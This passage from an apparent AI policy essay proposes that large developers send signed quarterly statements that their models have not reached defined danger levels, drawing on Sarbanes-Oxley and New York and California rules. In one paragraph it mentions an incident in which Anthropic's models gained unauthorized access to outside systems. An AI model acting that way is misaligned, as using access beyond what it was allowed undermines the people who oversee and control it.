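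### Signed statements that there is nothing to report

A government could also require each large developer to send a statement every three months, signed by a senior executive, that none of its models, released or not, has reached a defined level of danger. A company that could not truthfully sign would have to send a notice instead, so it could withhold a finding only by making a false statement or visibly refusing to sign.

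American regulators already use this method in other areas. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify its financial reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. New York's Department of Financial Services requires the banks and insurers it regulates to certify each year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules or acknowledge that they did not, and their highest-ranking executive must sign the statement. The same department will house the office that receives reports under the RAISE Act, so New York could use this requirement as a model.

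California has parts of such a system. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must regularly send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that made no assessment could argue that it has nothing to summarize. The state also bans certain false or misleading statements about risk, but the ban doesn't cover a company that makes no statement.

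The form should ask about testing as well as findings. In the example with 20 dangerous models, 92 developers were silent. If they all had to say whether they had tested, and the 30 that had not tested admitted it, officials would know where to begin their own tests. The other 62 would sign that they had tested and found nothing, and six of them would be lying. If the prospect of signing a false statement led three of those six to disclose their findings instead, about 5 percent of the remaining signed statements would be false, rather than about 10 percent.

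An executive might sign a false statement in good faith because nobody had passed on the bad news. To prevent this, the law could require the head of each testing team to sign for that team's results first. More people would then have to lie to hide a finding, and each would be a possible witness. The signatures would also help establish when the company knew.

Honest mistakes are a harder problem. If Anthropic had signed a statement in April that its models had gained no unauthorized access to outside systems, the statement would have been false but honest, because the company had not yet found the January incident. A fair law would require a company to report only what it knew after a reasonable search, and to correct the statement promptly if it later learned more. But companies and regulators would argue about which searches were reasonable. The California ban already excuses statements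 that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

A yes-or-no statement also works badly for a capability near a threshold. In August, an Anthropic executive could probably have signed in good faith that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, because the company's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. A better statement would include the estimate, its range of uncertainty and the evidence against the company's conclusion.

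Signed statements could also give developers more reason to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies gain by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. A developer that ran one weak biological test could sign a statement that it had tested and found nothing. The statement would therefore have to name the tests and the version of the model, so that an expert could see that the testing was weak.

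Even a truthful statement may come too late to warn officials. If statements were due at the end of each quarter, the developer with the biological finding of February 1 could say nothing until March 31 without signing anything false. Officials would still need a separate rule requiring developers to report such a finding within days.
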